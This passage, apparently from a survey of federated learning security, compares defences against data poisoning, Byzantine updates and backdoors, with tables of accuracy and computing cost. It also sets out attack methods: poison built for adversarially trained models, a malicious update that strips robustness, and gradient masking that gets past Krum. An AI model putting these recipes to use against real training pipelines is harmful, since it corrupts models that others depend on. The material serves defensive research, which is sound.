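All the labels are correct. The client trains with this gradient and sends its update as usual.

Each change to an image is meant to make the model misclassify that image, whereas Geiping and colleagues' simulated poison is meant to make it misclassify a different image.

The method was hard to run on realistic data. On a collection of handwritten characters from 3,500 users, training failed to converge when clients altered half their images from the start. It converged when Zizzo and colleagues had clients alter 10% of their images for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that. The resulting model classified 33.7% of altered characters correctly, while a model trained with plain FedAvg classified none correctly.

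### Combining it with robust aggregation

Zizzo and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training still works when some clients are Byzantine. They used 51 clients, which had equal shares of the data and all took part in every round, and tested three server aggregation rules. The first was Krum. The second was a trimmed mean, which for each parameter averages the $n-2f$ values closest to the median. The third was Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to choose $n-2f$ updates and then applies a trimmed mean to them.

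| Server rule and attack | MNIST, clean | MNIST, altered | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 99.1% | 90.9% | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| Trimmed mean, no attack | 99.0% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| Trimmed mean, 24 attackers | 94.0% | 46.2% | 70.0% | 50.5% |
| Bulyan, no attack | 99.1% | 92.7% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Bulyan, 12 attackers | 96.6% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 60.1% |
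| Krum, no attack | 97.4% | 81.8% | 85.5% | 70.0% |
| Krum, 24 attackers | 88.4% | 0.3% | 77.3% | 4.2% |

Under attack, the MNIST model with the trimmed mean lost five points of accuracy on clean images and about half its accuracy on altered ones. An operator who checked only clean accuracy would have missed most of the damage. The figures under attack for the trimmed mean and Bulyan are the best each model reached during training, and robustness under the trimmed mean fell quickly after its peak. Zizzo and colleagues concluded that only Bulyan gave meaningful protection, but Bulyan faced half as many attackers.

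They suggested that heavy trimming might itself harm robustness but left the question open. Without attackers, the trimmed mean and Bulyan barely reduced robustness, and only Krum on MNIST did noticeably worse than averaging. The large losses in robustness came from LIE, an attack that keeps malicious updates within the normal variation of honest ones.

A rough calculation shows how trimming can help this attack. When the trimmed mean is set to tolerate 24 attackers among 51 clients, it keeps only three values per parameter. The attackers all sent the same value, 1.5 standard deviations below the honest mean. If at least two honest values are lower than that, the median of the 51 values is malicious, and the rule averages three malicious values and discards every honest one. This happens for about 55% of parameters if honest values follow a normal curve.

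Even without an attack, trimming can reduce robustness if only some clients can make adversarial examples, because the server may discard what those clients contribute, just as it can discard updates from the only clients with a rare class. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested a federation in which only 15 of 40 clients could make adversarial examples. Robustness was 14% lower under the trimmed mean and 20% lower under the median than in a federation where every client altered 40% of its data.

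Against Krum, the attackers sent a model that only seemed robust. They retrained the layer with the fewest weights so that the model's scores became extreme and its gradients nearly vanished, which is a form of gradient masking. Changing only one small layer kept the update close enough to those of honest clients for Krum to choose it. The model classified 82.0% of altered MNIST images correctly in the standard gradient-based test, but only 0.3% when the testers rescaled its scores to restore the gradients.

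These experiments test whether robust aggregation can protect adversarial training. They don't show whether adversarial training reduces the harm from Byzantine clients, because they included no comparison with clients that trained normally under the same attacks.

### Poison that makes small changes to images

The best evidence that evasion adversarial training helps against poison concerns attackers who change training images slightly, keep the labels correct, and try to lower the model's overall accuracy. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved a guarantee for this case in centralised training. The idea is simple. If an attacker moves an image $x$ to $x'$ by at most $\epsilon$, the original $x$ is still within $\epsilon$ of $x'$. The worst loss near the poisoned image is therefore at least as large as the loss on the original:

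$$\mathcal{L}(x,y;w)\ \le\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x'+\delta,y;w)$$

Adversarial training minimises the average of the right-hand side over the data. If that average is small, the model must also do well on the original images, which the defender never sees. The guarantee fails if the attacker's bound is larger than the defender's, and training may not make the right-hand side small.

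Tao and colleagues then poisoned every training image in CIFAR-10 in six different ways. Ordinary training reached 9% to 61% accuracy on clean test images, and adversarial training reached 83% to 87%. Adding random noise within the same bound barely helped against most of the attacks. Without poison, ordinary training reached 94.6% and adversarial training 85.2%, so most of the remaining gap was the accuracy normally lost to adversarial training.

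Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found much the same with a stronger attack. For example, they altered pictures of dogs until a trained network classified them as cats, but kept the label "dog". A new model trained on such pictures classified cats as dogs. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.0%, compared with 94.6% for a model trained on clean data. The next best of the seven defences they tried, which clips gradients and adds noise to them, reached 24.6%. They warn that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and is inaccurate on larger problems. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it lowers a standard network's accuracy from 76% to 48% even without poison.

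In these tests the attacker had altered the whole training set, which would rarely happen in a federation. Fowl and colleagues also mixed poisoned and clean images. When a fifth of the images were poisoned, ordinary training reached 93.65% accuracy, compared with 93.90% for training on the clean four-fifths alone, so the poisoned images added nothing useful but did almost no harm. In a federation where a fifth of the clients poison their data this way, adversarial training could easily lower accuracy more than the attack does, at least if the honest clients have enough images of every class.

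The guarantee also assumes that the defender runs adversarial training on the poisoned images. This assumption would hold for an honest client whose data someone else had tampered with, but not for a malicious client.

### Wrong labels and arbitrary updates

In Tao and colleagues' theorem, changing a label counts as moving an example an infinite distance, so no finite $\epsilon$ covers label flipping. If a picture of a 7 is labelled "1", adversarial training teaches the model to classify that picture and every picture within $\epsilon$ of it as "1".

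This can make a wrong label more harmful. In the one-weight logistic regression used earlier, with $w=1$ and $x=1$, the ordinary gradient is $-0.269$ for a correctly labelled example and $+0.731$ for a mislabelled one, so four correctly labelled examples outweigh one mislabelled one.

If the client can now change $x$ by up to 0.3, the worst change for the correct label lowers $x$ to 0.7, giving a gradient of $(0.668-1)\times0.7=-0.232$. For the wrong label, the worst change raises $x$ to 1.3, giving a gradient of $0.786\times1.3=1.022$. Four correct examples now contribute only 0.93 in the opposite direction, so the wrong label outweighs them and the weight falls. A deep network may behave differently. Tao and colleagues cite work in which adversarial training helped against noisy labels, but their guarantee gives no reason to expect that help.

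Adversarial training is no protection against arbitrary updates either, because under plain averaging an attacker can still cancel whatever the honest clients send.

### Clients that undo the robustness

Kim and colleagues turned this into an attack on adversarial training itself. The attacker wants a shared model that works normally on clean inputs but is easy to fool with altered ones. Let $G$ be the current shared model, $R$ a model without the robustness, and $\gamma$ the number of equally weighted clients. The attacker sends

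$$U=G+\gamma(R-G)$$

This is a simpler version of the formula in Blanchard and colleagues' proof. Once training has settled, honest clients barely change the model, so the attacker doesn't need to know their updates.

The table gives accuracy on clean inputs, then on altered ones.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Adversarial training | After one client's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3%, 0.6% | 80.5%, 42.7% | 85.0%, 0.4% |
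| CIFAR-100 | 38.9%, 0.7% | 41.5%, 10.6% | 38.9%, 0.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | 80.1%, 0.0% | 80.9%, 51.6% | 82.2%, 0.1% |
| Fake news | 78.2%, 5.0% | 72.8%, 38.0% | 78.6%, 5.6% |

One malicious client removed nearly all the robustness, and clean accuracy rose on three of the four datasets. A server that ranks clients' models by their loss on clean trusted data, as FedGreed does, might even rank the weakened model above those of honest clients if the attacker sent it without scaling up the update.

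In this test, the attacker already had a suitable $R$. Kim and colleagues also showed how a few colluding clients can make one from the shared model. The clients train that model among themselves for ten rounds, partly on altered images with wrong labels, until it loses its robustness.

The median and a trimmed mean that cut 5% from each end both stopped the single large update. The attackers then spread the change over many rounds. After 20 rounds with five attackers among 40 clients, robustness on CIFAR-10 was 1.1% when the server trimmed 5% from each end and 12.0% when it trimmed 10%. But the attackers made up 12.5% of the clients, and Yin and colleagues' analysis requires trimming at least the attackers' share. With ten attackers, the server trimmed at most 20%, which was again too little. The results show the risk of underestimating the number of attackers, but they are weaker evidence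 against a correctly set trimmed mean.

The median mostly withstood the attacks until attackers made up more than half the clients. Kim and colleagues object that taking the median exposes individual updates to the server, but trimming also requires the server to compare individual values. As a compromise, they have the server take the median in the five layers where robust and ordinary models differ most, and trim in the rest. Against the attacks above, this raised robustness from 1.1% to 7.8% and from 12.0% to 22.5%, still far below the original 42.7%.

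Label flipping and random updates also lower the robustness of adversarially trained models by damaging the model as a whole. Both did less harm than the dedicated attack when the server used a trimmed mean.

### Poison made for an adversarially trained model

An attacker who only alters data can also get past adversarial training by designing the poison for it. Ordinary gradient-matching poison tends to fail because the model trains on altered versions of the poisoned images, whose gradients no longer match the target's. Zhang, Song and colleagues had the attacker train its own model adversarially and then match gradients on that model (*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). They also chose poisoned images on which the loss was already high, so that the learner's alterations would change them less.

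The attack altered 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 16 brightness levels and left the labels correct. When attacker and learner used the same type of network, the new poison made the model misclassify the chosen image in 62.5% of trials, compared with none for ordinary gradient matching. When the learner used a different type, the poison never worked on the unaltered target. The learner trained against changes of only 2 levels, an eighth of the attacker's limit, so a larger bound might have stopped more of the poison.

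Longer training made the attack succeed more often. With one poisoned dataset, it never succeeded after 40 passes over the data, succeeded in 62.5% of runs after 60, and succeeded every time after 80. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the model's robustness on test images had begun to fall by then.

Federated learning might make it easier for an attacker to prepare, because the server sends every client the hardened model. But a client sees only its own data, while the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work could read the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues left label flipping to future work.

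### Backdoors

Adversarial training can make some backdoors easier to plant. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small patch on some training images of one class and left the labels correct. They measured how often the patch made the trained model choose that class. Adversarial training raised this rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet.

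Their explanation is that adversarial training steers a network away from faint patterns that small changes can erase and towards features that survive such changes, such as a bright patch that always appears with one label. In the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the reviewer thought the finding was not a general trade-off so much as a tendency for robust models to pick up triggers more readily when the trigger agrees with the label. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a 2024 paper on the theory of such trade-offs, still describes the literature as showing a general one.

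Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that whether adversarial training stops a backdoor depends on which changes the model trains against. With the usual brightness changes of up to 12 levels, a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked every time. At 16 levels it almost stopped working, but clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%. When the training moved pixels around instead, the backdoor's success rate fell to 3.0%, with accuracy at 84.2%. With random movements that reduced accuracy by about as much, the success rate was 45.0%.

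Moving pixels distorts a trigger patch, so the model can't rely on it. This was much less effective against a faint pattern spread over the whole image, but small brightness changes worked well there. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Across seven attacks, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. Most of these attacks used wrong labels, but on no more than 5% of the images, and the defence worked by disrupting the trigger.

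These tests were centralised, so the defender could distort the attacker's patched images during training. In a federation, honest clients would have no patched images to distort unless they first reconstructed the trigger, as FLIP's clients do.

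## What each defence costs in accuracy and computing

The most direct comparison of preparation and filtering comes from centralised training. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained only its last layer on data in which 1% of the examples were poisoned using the bullseye polytope attack.

The experiments included three filters alongside the training methods. Activation clustering splits the training images into two groups according to the network's internal activations. Spectral signatures removes images whose features stand out along the direction in which the features vary most. Deep k-NN compares each image's label with those of the most similar images.

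| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 min |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.34% | 7 min |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% | 9 min |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.94% | 3 h 29 min |
| Evasion adversarial training, bound 8 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 min |
| Evasion adversarial training, bound 16 | 5% | 58.98% | 43 min |
| Simulated poison, $s=0.25$ | 90% | 91.24% | 31 min |
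| Simulated poison, $s=0.5$ | 70% | 89.83% | 35 min |
| Simulated poison, $s=0.75$ | 10% | 88.64% | 40 min |

With three quarters of each batch poisoned ($s=0.75$), training on simulated poison cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 10%, but it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and took five times as long as ordinary training. Two of the filters stopped the attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy or extra computing. The difference in protection could be chance, since it is only two successful attacks in 20 trials against none, but the difference in accuracy and computing is clear.

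This test favours filters, as Geiping and colleagues point out. Bullseye polytope crowds its poison around one point, where a filter can find it, and a defender who retrains only the last layer has little room to make the network more robust. They also gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, which an operator would not know. (Their appendix mentions this help for spectral signatures and deep k-NN but not for activation clustering.)

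Lower values of $s$ gave little protection for the extra training time. At $s=0.25$ the model kept nearly all its accuracy, but training still took almost four times as long and the attack succeeded 90% of the time. Most of the protection came from raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.75, which lowered accuracy by only another 1.2 points. Extending a straight line through the three running times to $s=0$ gives about 26 minutes, so most of the extra time seems to come from running an attack on every batch, however few images it alters.

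Evasion adversarial training protected the model about as well as simulating the poison and took about as long, but it reduced accuracy by 14 points even at the smaller bound. For a defender who chooses adversarial training against this kind of poison, simulating the poison is a much better use of the time.

### Training the whole network

Retraining one layer takes little computing time. When Geiping and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch, with gradient matching as the simulated attack, the time on one graphics card rose from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, about the same drop as before.

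Much of the difference in time comes from the choice of simulated attack. In another test, the defender retrained every layer of an existing network. This took 17 minutes without a defence, an hour with bullseye polytope as the simulated attack, and 4 hours 20 minutes with gradient matching. Simulating gradient matching took longer but gave no better protection against bullseye polytope attacks, which succeeded 8% of the time. They never succeeded when the defender had simulated bullseye polytope.

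Accuracy fell most in the test against MetaPoison, where the models trained without data augmentation. It dropped from 86.1% to 81.3% when the simulated attack was MetaPoison and to 78.4% when it was gradient matching. Gradient matching took only 70 minutes in that test, so the multiples above are rough.

The computing time also helps explain why outside tests are scarce. To test an adaptive attacker, a researcher has to train one hardened model for the attacker and another for the defender. Training both took about eight hours per trial, or 160 hours for 20 trials. Yang and colleagues' standard benchmark runs for 200 epochs, five times the 40 used here, so a single hardened model would take about 21 hours.

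A defender may be able to harden a network once and reuse it. Geiping and colleagues hardened a base network, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without the defence. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% when the defence stayed on throughout, and accuracy was the same. A server could in principle harden a base network and send it to clients that train only the last layer, though nobody seems to have tried this in a federation.

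### Backdoor patches reverse the order

The filters did much worse against a visible backdoor. The attacker stamped a 4-by-4-pixel patch, either a random checkerboard or a small Firefox logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from one class. The accuracies and times below are for the checkerboard, and those for the logo were similar.

| Defence | Success, checkerboard | Success, logo | Accuracy | Running time |
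|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% | 17 min |
| Spectral signatures | 68.6% | 83.9% | 77.3% | 23 min |
| Activation clustering | 79.7% | 86.8% | 81.1% | 29 min |
| Deep k-NN | 73.3% | 77.0% | 91.3% | 2 h 46 min |
| Random noise patches | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92.0% | 20 min |
| Optimised patches | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.8% | 6 h 8 min |
| Patches from other images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% | 17 min |

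None of the filters stopped either backdoor. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also lowered accuracy by 14 and 11 points, probably because they removed many clean images and left much of the poison in place. A filter that finds the poison reduces accuracy only slightly.

The best defence also needed the least computing. The defender cut a 16-by-16-pixel patch from one training image, pasted it onto another, and adjusted the label to reflect the mixture. This is CutMix, an existing data augmentation method, and it requires no attack algorithm. It lowered both attack success rates to about 26% and reduced accuracy by about half a point or less.

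The six-hour version used gradient matching to search for the most damaging patch content, but it barely helped, so more computing did not bring more protection. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the objective or the optimisation settings may have been unsuitable, or that the defender should also have optimised the patch's shape and position. Random noise patches worked well only against the checkerboard, which they resembled, so the choice of simulated poison mattered more than the amount of computing used to create it.

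### A budget for a phone

In a federation, the clients would have to do this extra training. Park and colleagues do not report running times for FedDefender, the method in which honest clients train on wrong labels, but their algorithm allows an estimate. Training consists mostly of forward passes, which compute the network's predictions, and backward passes, which compute gradients.

| Work on each batch | Forward passes | Backward passes |
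|---|---|---|
| Trial step on the borrowed labels | 1 | 1 |
| Update from the correct labels at the damaged parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Predictions of the shared model | 1 | 0 |
| Second update, with distillation | 1 | 1 |
| **FedDefender, total** | **4** | **3** |
| **Ordinary training** | **1** | **1** |

Rahman and colleagues count a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass. On that basis, ordinary training takes the work of 3 forward passes per image and FedDefender takes 10, or about 3.3 times as much. This estimate leaves out the small auxiliary classifier and assumes that the client looks for similar images within the batch, using features from the trial step. A separate pass for this search would raise the total to 11. FedDefender would need still more computing if Park and colleagues did not ignore second derivatives.

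Suppose a phone holds 640 images and goes through them once per round in ten batches of 64.

| Local training | Units per round | Time, if ordinary training takes 1 min |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,920 | 1 min |
| Ordinary, plus AntiFLipper's accuracy check on all images | 2,560 | 1 min 20 s |
| Trial step and corrected update only | 3,840 | 2 min |
| Full FedDefender | 6,400 | 3 min 20 s |

AntiFLipper, the detector that asks each client to test the shared model on its own data, adds a third to the clients' computing here, where they train for one pass per round. Rahman and colleagues estimate 11% because their clients train for three passes per round. Testing on only a tenth of the images would reduce the addition here to about 3%.

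Over 50 rounds, FedDefender increases the phone's computing time from 50 minutes to 2 hours 47 minutes. The phone also has to store the shared model and a second set of its own parameters during the trial step. For ResNet18, with 11 million parameters at four bytes each, this takes roughly 90 megabytes of extra memory, but FedDefender does not increase the size of the upload.

Slow clients could also weaken the defence. Servers typically wait one to ten minutes for replies, but a phone that needs four minutes for ordinary training would need more than 13 for FedDefender. Malicious clients skip the extra work and reply on time. If a round starts with eight honest clients and two malicious ones, and half the honest clients miss the deadline, the malicious share rises from 20% to 33%.

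By this estimate, a client could make three ordinary training passes over its data with slightly less computing than FedDefender uses. Park and colleagues don't test this, since they compare methods at the same number of passes rather than the same amount of computing. Three ordinary passes might not help, because longer local training on uneven data can make clients' models diverge, but without the test it is hard to say how much the simulated poison itself improves accuracy.

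### The price when nobody attacks

An operator pays for a defence in every training run, including those without an attacker. If a defence costs $c$ points of accuracy without an attack and saves $g$ points under attack, it raises accuracy on average only if the probability of an attack exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

Fang and colleagues report that on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 categories, the trimmed mean raised the error from 17% to 21% without an attack. Under label flipping, with 20% of clients malicious, it lowered the error from 32% to 28%. Both $c$ and $g$ are 4 points, so the trimmed mean lowers the expected error only if label flipping is more likely than not.

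On Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean raised the error from 18% to 21% without an attack and from 21% to 29% under label flipping. An operator would have to justify using it by its protection against other attacks, such as enlarged backdoor updates, under which the error was 63% with plain averaging and 26% with the trimmed mean. Without an attack, adding copies of one client's update, as FoundationFL does, removed the trimmed mean's added error on both Fashion-MNIST and Purchase. Under label flipping, it lowered the error to 18% on Fashion-MNIST and 20% on Purchase.

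FedDefender's $c$ is unknown, because Park and colleagues report no accuracy without attackers. The method may well lose no accuracy when all clients are honest, and only require more computing. But Geiping and colleagues' training on simulated poison lowered accuracy on clean data by more than three points, so one shouldn't assume that FedDefender loses none. One run of FedDefender without attackers on each dataset would be enough to measure $c$.

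### Who does the extra work

Preparing the clients takes a small amount of extra computing, but every client repeats it in every round. In a run of 100 rounds with ten honest clients per round, FedDefender adds 7 units of computing for every 3 of ordinary training, so the extra work equals about 2,330 ordinary client-rounds. This work uses the client owners' time and battery life. The server cannot easily check that clients have done it, and an honest client might skip it to save power.

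When the server simulates attacks, the operator does the extra computing. To train their aggregation network, Wan and Chen ran federated training three times for each simulated attack. With the same ten clients and 100 rounds, three runs would take 3,000 client-rounds, about as much computing as FedDefender adds, though less if the server's dataset is small. But the server does this work before the real training starts and can reuse the result, and the clients do nothing extra. Jiang and colleagues' detector likewise needs 100 practice models before the first round. Li and colleagues' policy needs a long simulation beforehand and keeps adapting during early rounds, so the server does extra computing at both stages.

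Detectors and robust rules run on the server in every round, and the amount of computation they need varies enormously. Krum compares every pair of updates. For ten ResNet18 updates, it makes 45 comparisons of 11 million numbers each. This takes about half a billion multiplications, roughly what ResNet18 needs to classify one CIFAR-10 image. Testing each client's model on trusted data takes far more computation. When Kritharakis and colleagues tested ten models on 5,000 images, the server had to make 50,000 predictions per round. A server with a graphics card can still manage this, and the phones do no extra work.

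### Measured server times

*H+* (2025) gives the standard growth rates in computation for $M$ clients and $p$ parameters: $pM^2$ for Krum and $pM\log M$ for the coordinate-wise median. Going from 20 clients to 200 therefore multiplies Krum's computation by 100 and the median's by about 18.

These rates provide little information about small federations. In *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum took 7.1 milliseconds per round, Multi-Krum 8.2, the coordinate-wise median 29.4 and the geometric median 76.4. The paper's own method, which also analyses the directions in which updates vary, was slower than all four.

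Measured times also depend heavily on the code. *MARS* (2025), which proposes a backdoor defence, and Rahman and colleagues both timed servers combining 20 ResNet18 updates per round on CIFAR-10.

| Experiment | Plain average | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, even split | 0.05 s | 0.69 s | 1.49 s |
| *MARS* | 2.07 s | 28.87 s | 3.87 s |

Multi-Krum took 42 times as long in one experiment as in the other. FLAME took twice as long as Multi-Krum in the first but was seven times as fast in the second. Different hardware might explain a uniform slowdown, but probably not this change in order. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) offers a likely reason. In its tests with 20 to 200 clients, methods that handled all the updates in one batch of matrix operations stayed fast, while one that ran every client's model to score it scaled badly.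 Claims that one defence is faster than another should therefore carry little weight unless the same team has implemented both efficiently.

A defence that checks updates quickly can still lengthen other parts of a training round. The defence in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds per round on the server, the same as Multi-Krum, but it also lengthened training on the clients. *FL-OA* (2026) hands the checking of updates to an outside auditor. The auditing took less time than Krum, but the two schemes with outside auditors had the longest rounds when measured across the devices, network and server together.

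The server's workload may matter more for very large models. *TinyGuard* (2026) replaces each update with a short statistical summary, so the server avoids comparing full updates in pairs. Its accuracy came within 3 to 4% of heavier defences, which is a noticeable loss in exchange for saving server time. According to the paper, the older rules become infeasible for models with billions of parameters. Memory seems a more serious obstacle than arithmetic. An update with a billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, so 100 updates need 400 gigabytes. For a plain average, the server can add each update to a running total and then delete it, but the median and Krum need all the updates at once.

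### Honest clients removed by mistake

The largest drawback of detection may be the data it discards. Krum is the extreme case, because it keeps only one update per round. On MNIST with 100 honest clients and no attack, Fang and colleagues measured an error of 10% with Krum, 9% with FoolsGold and 7% with FLAME, compared with 5% for plain averaging.

Mistakenly removing an honest client does more harm when no other client holds similar data. If ten clients have the same mixture of ten classes, removing one leaves 90% of the examples of every class and barely affects accuracy. But removing the only client with examples of a class can lower accuracy on a balanced test by up to ten percentage points. In tests without attackers, the mistakes made by Zafar and colleagues' filter did not reduce accuracy when CIFAR-10 data was spread almost evenly across clients, but they ruined the model when Fashion-MNIST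 data was spread very unevenly.

A detector can also lower accuracy during an attack. In Rahman and colleagues' tests on mildly uneven CIFAR-10 data, with 40% of clients flipping labels, FLAME averaged 37.8% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for plain averaging. It also took 27 times as long on the server. FLAME reached 67.3% when the data was evenly divided, so uneven data probably led it to exclude the wrong clients.

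The server may not detect such a loss. Suppose nine hospitals report that the shared model is 90% accurate on their patients and the tenth, which has unusual patients, reports 70%. The average is 88%. If the server removes the tenth hospital, the average rises to 90%, even if the model's accuracy on that hospital's patients then drops to 50%. AntiFLipper averages only over the remaining clients and stops sending the model to removed clients, so it would never receive the lower figure. An operator could watch for such drops by testing the model on removed clients' data without using their updates.
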